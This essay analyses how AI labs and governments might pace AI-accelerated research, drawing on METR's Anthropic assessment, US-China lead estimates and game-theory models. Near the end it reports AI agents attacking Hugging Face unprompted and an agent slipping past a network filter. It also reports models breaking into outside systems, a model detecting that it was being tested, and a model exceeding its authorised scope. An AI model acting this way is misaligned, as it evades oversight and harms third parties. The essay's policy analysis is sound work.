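People could therefore stay involved while progress still became several times faster. But review now takes up 71% of the cycle instead of 20%, and managers will notice this. Halving review to ten days would make development 5.6 times as fast as it originally was. A rival that dropped review would finish each cycle in eight days, 20 days sooner than the careful company.

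The amount of work to review also grows. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. An engineer who used to spend five hours a week reading colleagues' code would need 40 to read eight times as much with the same care. Reviewers without that time have to skim, check a sample, or ask another AI system to help. AI help keeps development fast, but reviewers then need a way to know that system is reliable.

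Reading code also does little about a system that misbehaves while it works. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without being asked, so someone could have approved their assignment without approving the attack. Supervisors need to limit what such agents can reach, watch what the agents do, and be able to stop them quickly.

### Whether reviewers are keeping up

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent research group, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of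 the current acceleration to AI assistance, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

People still run the research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that most of the acceleration came from researchers using AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Staff with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. Overall progress only doubled, so if that figure is even roughly right, other parts of the process must have sped up much less. But the figure is based on informal polls and interviews. METR also found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

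80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the early-warning threshold Anthropic set itself as AI speeding up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Before reaching it, the company plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development. In August, Anthropic reported that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

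That review appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it concerned. Anthropic finished training two more models between August and October. METR's role was not to approve each model, and an evaluator with permanent access could presumably work faster. But if a threshold is supposed to trigger precautions, it is not much use to learn four months later that a company may have crossed it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

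### The speed limit on self-improvement

As AI speeds up research, there is less time to check each new model before it starts work on the next. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would set a minimum for that time. METR's assessment took 77 days, so a review of that length could fit into a 90-day wait but not into the 14 days Anthropic has adopted. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei said the wait could grow over time.

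In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait much too short. He supposes that self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude to reach the level that concerns him. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter, as in the AI Futures Project's simulation, because researchers keep working with older models during each wait.

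A waiting period ends whether or not the reviewers have finished. An approval point holds the model back until a reviewer is satisfied with it, which protects better against unexpected problems but gives the reviewer much more power. The two could be combined, with a minimum wait to give reviewers enough time and a required approval to make sure they use that time to review the model.

The timing of a slowdown matters too. Gan simulates a harsher variant of the waiting period, in which capability researchers must always use a model from a fixed number of months earlier. When there is no rival, this lowers the risk posed by the leader's own systems from 75% to 68%. With a follower racing, it raises the total risk from 80% to 87%, because most of the delay comes late, when the systems are dangerous and the follower can catch up. Amodei's wait is probably far milder, since the lag in Gan's companion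 study of a single laboratory is 21 months. But a speed limit that only begins to slow development near the end has the same weakness.

Limiting capability research to 5% of compute throughout, with 25% for safety, does better in the simulation. It spreads the delay over the whole period and leaves a 41% risk, assuming the first to finish ends the danger.

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that each laboratory work out how fast it can advance safely and commit to going no faster, unless it would fall behind "a demonstrably less cautious competitor". This exception makes the commitment easier to make, but a company that thinks its rivals are careless could invoke it almost immediately. An outside body would need to judge which competitor was less cautious.

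### Unused compute and delayed benefits

One objection to pausing is that chips accumulate during a pause, so development jumps forward when it ends. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, and four times as much compute makes capability research twice as fast. A company that resumed after a year with its usual share of compute would work twice as fast as before the pause. This jump reduces the benefit of the pause but doesn't cancel it. The 29% risk for a leader's pause already includes this effect, because the leader in that simulation restarts with everything it has accumulated.

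A company could also avoid the jump. After a year, it could repeat its original development schedule using an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety research. Gan finds that a year of safety research followed by this slower restart leaves an 8% risk, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as assumed. Somebody would have to keep enforcing the limit on capability research after the pause. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research, and genuine safety work can make models more capable.

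Delay also harms people who would have benefited from AI sooner. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In Gan's model, if a year of safety research is followed by the slower restart, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two years. If safety research is as productive as assumed, the version with the smallest loss takes 7.5 months, and customers lose 4.1%. Gan does not weigh these losses against the lower risk of catastrophe.

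A company can gain some of the safety benefit without delaying capabilities if it takes compute for safety research from customer services rather than capability research. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the risk from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under the lower starting estimate. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. For someone who puts the risk at 5%, a similar proportional reduction would be only about 2.5 percentage points, which might not seem worth losing two months of medical progress.

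This is also the measure a racing rival can exploit least. Gan finds that raising safety research to 25% of compute, by taking compute from customers, leaves the leader's lead intact and lowers the total risk from 80% to 57%, although it achieves almost nothing if the follower continues to completion. Gan assumes the leader's stock of chips keeps growing at the same rate, but a company that turned away paying customers might struggle to buy as many.

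## How far a leading country can slow down on its own

A country that slows its own laboratories without an agreement can be overtaken by rivals that keep going. Amodei thinks the size of its lead limits how far it can slow down. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI policy institute GovAI, quotes him as writing that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead. On that reasoning, a six-month lead allows a slowdown of up to six months. The real limit is probably longer, because Chinese laboratories get part of their progress from American models and would lose some of it if those models stopped improving.

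### How large the lead is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scores models on a single capabilities index. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and the gap has stayed between four and 14 months.

Epoch AI dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. Its writer therefore adds two months to the lead, bringing it to about nine months. The two months are a personal estimate, but Anthropic did hold its Mythos model back from February to June.

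The gap is shorter when measured by open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put the best Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind closed frontier models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. This measure excludes any stronger models that Chinese companies have not released. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that Chinese laboratories seem to be moving towards withholding such models, so the true gap could be smaller still.

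The most recent figures, however, suggest that the American lead over China may widen. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months as the United States tightens access to chips and models. It also reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on an index compiled by the company Artificial Analysis, while the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in a way that slightly disadvantaged Chinese models.

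Some of the disagreement about the size of the American lead comes from comparing different things. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) contrasts two estimates. Stanford University's AI Index suggests that China has largely erased the American advantage in quality, while David Sacks, a former White House adviser, put the lead at six to nine months. Both could be right, since two models can score almost equally on an easy test even if one came out half a year earlier.

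The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two measures that people often confuse. Most published figures give the first, which is how long ago the leader had the follower's current capability. The second is the catch-up time, the number of months the follower would need to reach today's frontier if the leader stopped. A government deciding how long it can stop needs to know the catch-up time.

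### What China gains from American progress

The two answers differ because of diffusion, the progress a follower gains from the leader's models, methods, data or staff. The best-documented kind is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another. American companies now spend more than half their compute on techniques related to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions to a problem and learns from the ones that work. Distillation lets a follower skip much of this search, as the Hindustan Times article *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* explains.

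Chinese companies do this on a large scale. Toner (2026) told the Senate that Anthropic had reported three of them using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. By September, Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages from five companies in five months, according to Hindustan Times. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding behind another, because followers benefit in other ways too. They can buy training data a few months later for a fraction of its original price, read about techniques that have already worked, or steal secrets.

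The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has tried to estimate how much distillation narrows the American lead. As ChinaTalk describes the calculation, the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. That advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past. Distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months, leaving roughly the gap that Epoch AI observes. 80,000 Hours compares the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

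Based on these numbers, each doubling of compute is worth about 3.25 months, since sixteen times the compute is four doublings. Four times as many chips is two doublings, or about 6.5 months.

The result depends heavily on the compute ratio. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gave an older estimate, that the United States had five times China's compute and a lead of three to six months. At 3.25 months of lead per doubling of compute, a fivefold advantage should produce a lead of 7.5 months. Distillation would then have to account for the difference of 1.5 to 4.5 months.

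The evidence on distillation is thin. The Institute relied partly on experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8% by training it on 800,000 examples from the company's own most powerful model. That is a big gain, but the small model was far weaker than the one that produced the examples. A Chinese model that is only six months behind the best American one has less to gain from distillation.

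Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the impact of the distillation campaigns that Anthropic disclosed "very mixed". Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that distillation improves models only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories have made genuine innovations. If those innovations close part of the gap, Chinese laboratories would lose less from a halt in American progress than the Institute's figure suggests.

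Followers can also copy ideas without copying outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes a small academic team that nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, sometimes using several times less training compute. Epoch AI still doubts that copying ideas is enough to make up for a large shortage of compute.

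ChinaTalk suspects that all forms of drafting together are worth more than 6.5 months. This is hard to reconcile with its other adjustment, which puts the true lead at nine months. If both are right, China would be more than 15.5 months behind without drafting, but the compute gap accounts for only 13 months. Either one of these figures is wrong or American laboratories have an advantage besides compute.

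### Why a halted leader stays ahead longer than its lead

Ámbito's *China depende cada vez más de copiar la inteligencia artificial estadounidense* reports that some experts compare China to a water-skier behind an American speedboat, who slows down when the boat does. The analogy goes a little too far, because Chinese laboratories also do their own research and would keep making progress if American laboratories stopped.

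Suppose the follower is 60 points behind on some scale of capability and both countries advance ten points a month, so the lead is six months. Two of the follower's ten points come from its own research and eight from diffusion. If the leader halts, the follower gains ten points a month at first, then slows down because there is less left to copy. When the gap has shrunk to 30 points, diffusion adds only four points a month, and total progress falls to six. Towards the end, the follower gains little beyond the two points a month from its own research. It takes 12 months to catch up, compared with six if all ten points came from its own research.

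Gan derives this from the assumption that diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. Call that share d, the size of the gap G, and the follower's own monthly progress a. The gap then shrinks by a + d × G a month, and it reaches zero after

ln(1 + u) / d months,

where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader halts. In the example, d is 8/60, or 0.133, and u is 8/2, or 4. The catch-up time is therefore ln(5)/0.133, which is 12 months. If the follower keeps pace with less and less diffusion, the catch-up time falls towards the lead itself, six months.

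The 12 months, however, are an input based on the AI Futures Project's judgment that a rival four to eight months behind would need about a year to catch a halted leader. Gan calculated how much diffusion this implies. For a six-month lead, in a version where both countries' research accelerates, diffusion would have to account for 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share directly.

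The Institute for Progress's compute ratio offers a rough check on this version, in which the follower does as much research of its own as it could with 1.7% of the leader's compute. A sixteenfold gap gives China about 6%. Research speed in the model rises with the square root of compute, so a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute works at a quarter of its speed. Gan finds that a follower with 27% of the leader's speed and the same six-month lag catches up in 9.1 months. With as much compute as the leader and no copying, it would need only 4.4 months. For China today, nine months looks like a safer planning figure than 12, although American models held in-house would lengthen it somewhat.

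The formula also assumes that the follower doesn't change its methods. ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming has already banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that he thought copying Claude would at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to get ahead. If other laboratories put more into original research once American progress stopped, they would catch up sooner.

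A leader can slow down and still stay ahead indefinitely, as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower's own research, which adds two points a month in the example. If the leader moved at five points a month, half its normal speed, its lead would shrink from 60 points and level off at 22.5. If it then stopped completely, the follower would catch up in about seven months, instead of the 12 it would need to close a 60-point gap.

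In the accelerating version, a leader can cut capability research from 50% of its compute to 0.85% and still finish first, but the follower catches up just as the leader finishes. If the leader cuts capability research to 0.5% and uses a quarter of its compute for safety research, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

### Limiting inputs and delaying releases

ChinaTalk expects that the United States would lose a chunk of its lead, but probably not all of it, if it limited compute or automated research. If each doubling of the American compute advantage adds 3.25 months to the lead, a rule that halved the compute American laboratories could use for research would reduce their advantage from 16 times to eight and shorten the lead by 3.25 months. Cutting that compute by three quarters would shorten it by 6.5 months. The loss would be somewhat smaller in practice, because rivals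 would have less American progress to copy.

If the United States kept a fixed ceiling on its compute while China kept buying chips, it would lose another three months or so of its lead each time Chinese laboratories doubled their compute. Setting the ceiling at a fixed fraction of a growing stock of chips would avoid that problem, but development would speed up again as the stock grew.

ChinaTalk concludes that longer release delays would probably preserve the true gap between American and Chinese models, including unreleased ones, and might widen it. Suppose a Chinese laboratory is six months behind the best model inside an American company, and American companies release each model six months after finishing it. The newest American model the Chinese laboratory can query is then no better than its own, so the laboratory would gain almost nothing by distilling it.

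Delaying releases would make it harder for rivals to distill a leading country's models. But rivals could still learn from published research and from researchers who change jobs, and spies could still steal unreleased models. People who measure the lead by release dates would also see it shrink, even if the real lead grew, and might press for an end to the delays.

A release delay does little to slow the development of dangerous capabilities, so it is more useful when combined with a limit on inputs. That limit uses up some of the lead that the delay preserves. American laboratories would lose revenue during the delay, though ChinaTalk notes that the revenue wouldn't necessarily go to their Chinese competitors.

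### Rules that can raise the total risk

Even if the leader stays ahead, the follower's systems are a source of danger in their own right. A rule that makes the leader's AI safer can therefore make the world less safe, and Gan finds two that do. One is the research lag described earlier, which makes researchers use an older model. The other is a ceiling on monthly risk, which slows development just enough to keep the danger at a set level and moves the spare compute into safety research. With no rival, the ceiling reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%. With a racing follower, both rules raise the total:

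| Rule in the leading country | Total risk | Catastrophe starts with the leader's AI | Catastrophe starts with the follower's AI | Shortest catch-up time along the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (both race) | 80% | 67% | 13% | 9.9 months |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 49% | 47% | 1.5 months |
| Research with an older model | 87% | 51% | 36% | 3.9 months |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 4.5 months |

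Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding. The table assumes that the first country to complete the climb ends the danger from both countries.

The ceiling and the lag do badly because they cause most of their delay late in development, when AI is most dangerous. While the leader waits, the follower catches up with less safety knowledge. Fixed shares of compute spread the delay over the whole of development.

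These percentages assume a 75% starting risk and a follower that does not respond, but the explanation for them applies more widely. Amodei's capability thresholds would probably also delay development most at high capability, where it is hardest for developers to show that a model is safe. A country that adopted the thresholds on its own should expect some of the same effect.

### Gaining time from chip controls and closed models

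The United States can also extend the catch-up time by slowing its rival. Export controls on chips slow the follower's own research, while measures against distillation slow diffusion. Gan calculates that, with a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, cutting either the follower's research speed or diffusion by a tenth adds about 0.6 months to the catch-up time. Cutting research speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5 months, and halving diffusion raises it to 14.9. Halving diffusion would let the leader pause for 15 months instead of 12, which would lower the total risk from 29% to 18%.

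The success of chip controls depends heavily on enforcement. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes a failure in which TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, supplied Huawei with about three million chip dies through a proxy company. Together with Huawei's designs, the dies gave China the computing power of about a million Nvidia H100 chips. By comparison, even the highest estimates of smuggling usually involved only tens of thousands of chips.

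Better enforcement has had visible effects. Under American pressure, Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours.

The largest loophole was that Chinese companies could rent chips abroad. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. The US Commerce Department has since tightened its rules on renting to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has allegedly postponed releases for lack of chips, and that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. These early press reports suggest that rented chips mattered.

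80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. Without those chips, the American compute advantage would triple. If each doubling of that advantage adds 3.25 months to the lead, tripling it would add about five months. The achievable gain is smaller because Washington cannot remove chips already installed in China.

Anthropic claims that tighter controls on chips and distillation together might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict, but independent researchers share its doubts about Chinese hardware. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that Chinese chips were improving on many measures but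 still faced major bottlenecks.

In 2025, Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* found that chip restrictions had hurt Chinese companies most when they tried to serve users. Chip shortages may therefore do less to delay new models than to slow down chatbots already in use.

American laboratories have also made distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers collect 90–99% less data than before. At OpenAI, testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now do so in less than 1%. ChinaTalk reports these figures, which come from the companies themselves. They measure how much data gets out and don't yet show that Chinese models are improving more slowly.

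Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the new defences. Resellers offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that the sale of these conversations makes distillation hard to stop entirely, because the accounts that produced them may be legitimate.

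Programming skill is especially hard to protect from copying. A customer who uses Claude to write software can see the code it writes and the actions it takes, even though Anthropic hides its reasoning. A follower can copy the code and actions, and check the code by running tests. In ChinaTalk's view, programming is the skill China has copied most, and it is also the one that matters most for recursive self-improvement.

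The commercial cost seems bearable. Anthropic might give up about 5–7% of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times. A greater worry is that Chinese laboratories will learn to work without American models. Gan finds that if a follower six months behind replaced half of its diffusion with its own research and kept pace, its catch-up time would fall from 12 months to 7.6. Cutting off diffusion therefore delays the follower only to the extent that it fails to replace that diffusion, and a shortage of chips makes replacement harder.

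### Whether any lead would feel large enough

Amodei wants to keep the lead as large as possible so that democracies have room to slow down. Qian asked people in Washington who shared this view how large the lead would have to be, and none had a clear answer. She argues the problem is mainly psychological. Chinese models have consistently trailed in evaluations over the past year, but Americans keep finding other reasons to think China is about to win.

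Several of those reasons have little to do with frontier models. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that electricity can't replace missing chips. Prominent researchers have gone home to China, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down.

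Sacks's statements fit this pattern. 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying that with a lead of six to nine months, "every month counts". In July, after Kimi K3 reached the top of a coding leaderboard, he argued that the United States could not risk slowing AI down with excessive regulation, according to NDTV. Someone who reasons this way treats a narrow lead as a reason to hurry, and it is hard to see how large a lead would have to be to justify stopping.

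Some worries about China's other strengths are still reasonable. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) warns that Chinese factories can use open models to generate valuable industrial data, an advantage that limits on training compute may not prevent. A frontier lead will not fully reassure a government that cares about industrial power. But that government would have the same worry without a slowdown. To use it as an argument against slowing down, the government would need to show that a few months' delay in training frontier models made the problem worse.

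A leading country could decide in advance how large a lead it needs before slowing down, so that the requirement doesn't keep growing. For example, Congress could require a three-month slowdown whenever independent analysts estimate that rivals would need at least nine months to catch up, and end the slowdown if the estimate fell below six. Without such a threshold, the United States could spend years speeding up its own development to widen its lead, and use up the early months when waiting does the most for safety in Gan's simulations.

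## Restraint among competing companies

Unlike rival governments, American AI companies answer to the same courts and regulators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack on Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into the whole industry, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Companies also find it harder than governments do to keep secrets from each other, because staff change jobs and some speak out when they leave.

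A delay hurts a company much sooner than it hurts a country. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez (2026) points out that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. She concludes that no company wants to slow down first, even if all of them think a slowdown would make AI safer.

### When profit alone favours restraint

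In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when companies that care only about profit would slow down without being forced to. In their model, each of two companies chooses a speed between zero (a pause) and one (full speed) and can change it at any time. The safe level of capability, meaning the level that researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed rate g between zero and one. There is no danger while both companies stay at or below that level. Once either passes it, both face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

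Racing means always going at full speed. Under pacing, two companies that are level advance together at rate g, right at the safe limit. If one is ahead, the follower goes at full speed and the leader eventually waits for it.

A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, β. Call the risk of disaster above the safe level λ. (If the risk grows as capability gets further ahead, λ is the constant risk that would make racing equally profitable.) There are three possibilities:

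- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

For example, suppose a month of full-speed progress raises a company's profits by 4% and lowers its rival's by 2%, and safety advances at half of full speed. The two boundaries are then 1% and 2% a month. Two companies that face a risk of disaster just under 1% a month will race, although this amounts to about an 11% chance in a year. They accept this risk because a disaster costs them only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if companies also counted the harm to everyone else.

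Faster progress in safety makes pacing more attractive, because a company that keeps to the safe limit gives up less. If safety advanced at three quarters of full speed, the boundaries in the example would fall to 0.5% and 1%. Patience also helps when risk grows over the course of a race, because a patient company gives more weight to the dangerous later stages.

Between the two boundaries, the companies are in an assurance game. Both would be better off if both paced, but neither can make that happen by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader paces until its rival catches up, then finds that the rival keeps racing. The leader earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start.

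Pacing also has to begin early. If capability is already far above the safe level, companies lose too much profit by waiting for safety to catch up, and existing systems remain dangerous in the meantime. Companies that would have paced themselves at the start then prefer to race.

The model has only two companies, though more than two build frontier AI, and it leaves out that safety research advances faster if companies spend more on it. Both companies in the model also agree on the risk, whereas in practice one company that is optimistic about the risk can be enough to start a race.

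### What a hidden model is worth

In the model so far, each company sees its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then add a lag of L months before a new capability becomes public. A company that secretly goes at full speed while its rival keeps to rate g gains L(1 − g) months of full-speed progress. With a six-month lag and g at 0.5, it gains three months. The rival can start racing once it finds out, but both companies then move at the same speed, so the cheater keeps its lead.

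Pacing can survive a longer lag when racing is more dangerous. In the example above, suppose also that a company values profits 3% less for each month it must wait for them. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, pacing survives a lag of up to five months if the risk is 1.1% a month, and up to 31 months if it is 1.5%. If the risk is above 2%, pacing survives any lag. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when companies only slightly prefer restraint.

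Models sometimes remain unreleased for several months after training. METR found three unreleased models inside Anthropic, and The Indian Express reports that the first finished training in July and the last in September or October. Outsiders who could see only public models had less reason to think that Anthropic was speeding up. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding the internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

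### Changed pledges and actual pauses

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI's safety framework has since 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

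A conditional promise can still be a good one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company's threat to race if the other does can keep both pacing. But the companies that pace together in the model are level with each other, while Anthropic's new policy frees it from pausing when a rival is level. If every company adopted that policy, a close race would have no pauses.

Both companies slowed down in 2026, though not by agreement. In August, OpenAI paused the final training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face the month before. Rodriguez gives another trigger, the discovery that OpenAI's new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. OpenAI used the time to tighten security and run more tests. About half the time, Astra could tell it was being tested, and Rodriguez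 says the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether it was safe. OpenAI still began releasing it on 3 September.

That pause had no visible effect on sales. The Business Times put OpenAI's annualized revenue at over $40 billion in mid-August, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it at nearly $70 billion by the end of September. The figures may not be comparable, and nobody knows how fast revenue would have grown without the pause.

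OpenAI paused again in September after an agent in training got around a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that the company stopped that training run and paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI set no end date for the pause and said it would resume training once it was confident in new safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Losing a planned release is a clearer commercial cost than anything that followed the August pause.

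Anthropic's models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In a post on 31 August, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It released a new model the next day, so customers would have noticed little. The setback from delaying its next big training run from November to January won't be visible until 2027.

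These cases suggest that a leading company can stop some of its work for a few weeks without an obvious loss of customers. They provide much less evidence about a pause of several months. OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed down at about the same time in August, so neither gave the other much chance to gain an advantage. And each company decided for itself when it had done enough to resume.

### Whether companies race to the top

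Amodei argues that competition can lower safety standards but can also raise them, which he calls a "race to the top". A company known for a responsible practice attracts people who care about that practice, and its rivals copy it to compete for them. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that once a few have done so, other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. He thinks the leading company has the most influence, but accepts that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

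Embedded evaluators are a good public test of whether one company's restraint influences another, since OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to admit them. But Zvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that when OpenAI announced its programme in November, it cited the White House accord and left out the promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, had made in September. The accord and the uproar over Hugging Face could explain OpenAI's decision at least as well as Anthropic's example does.

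Amodei also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead to do what it thought right. Outsiders could see that it held back Mythos, but they have to rely on the company's own account of how much revenue or lead it gave up by doing so.

Zvi objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence to lead on safety, which encourages rivals to race too. He also worries that candidates may praise a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up, which fits the first objection. OpenAI's programme suggests that rivals may copy a popular practice in a weaker form. Neither case suggests that the race to the top has made anyone slow down.

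### Embedded evaluators in practice

Government examiners work permanently inside the largest American banks. Amodei cites them as a precedent for embedded evaluators, and Anthropic made the same comparison when it let in a team from METR in October, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Karpf (2026) replies in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the examiners are there only because the government requires it, and that monitoring doesn't work without the threat of heavy fines. He thinks a closer comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. He also argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the company employees they sit beside will eventually apply for jobs at the company.

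METR can publish its findings, which gives evaluators one advantage over bank examiners, who keep most of what they learn confidential. A rival needs published findings before it can rely on a company's promise to slow down.

The promise was "employee-like access". METR has six people inside Anthropic, and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, has six inside OpenAI, but on very different terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* sets out METR's terms, while Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describe Apollo's.

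| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk staff see them | Code, data and model versions, for agreed models, periods and questions |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Employees approved by OpenAI; Apollo has to involve the company before talking substantively with others |
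| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
| Publication | No company approval; METR may publicly dispute redactions | OpenAI may redact evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of OpenAI's evaluators can read employees' Slack messages.

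OpenAI's other evaluators have narrower assignments. METR will look for misbehaviour in a single large training run. Transluce has six weeks to review alignment tests and can't tell the public about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Zvi notes that nobody has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, so the programme couldn't yet confirm a promise to slow down. OpenAI says that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to work more closely with these evaluators.

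METR's access at Anthropic comes much closer to the promise, but six people have to keep up with a great deal of material while designing their own tests. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs makes this point in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, contrasting them with the rotating teams of examiners at large banks.

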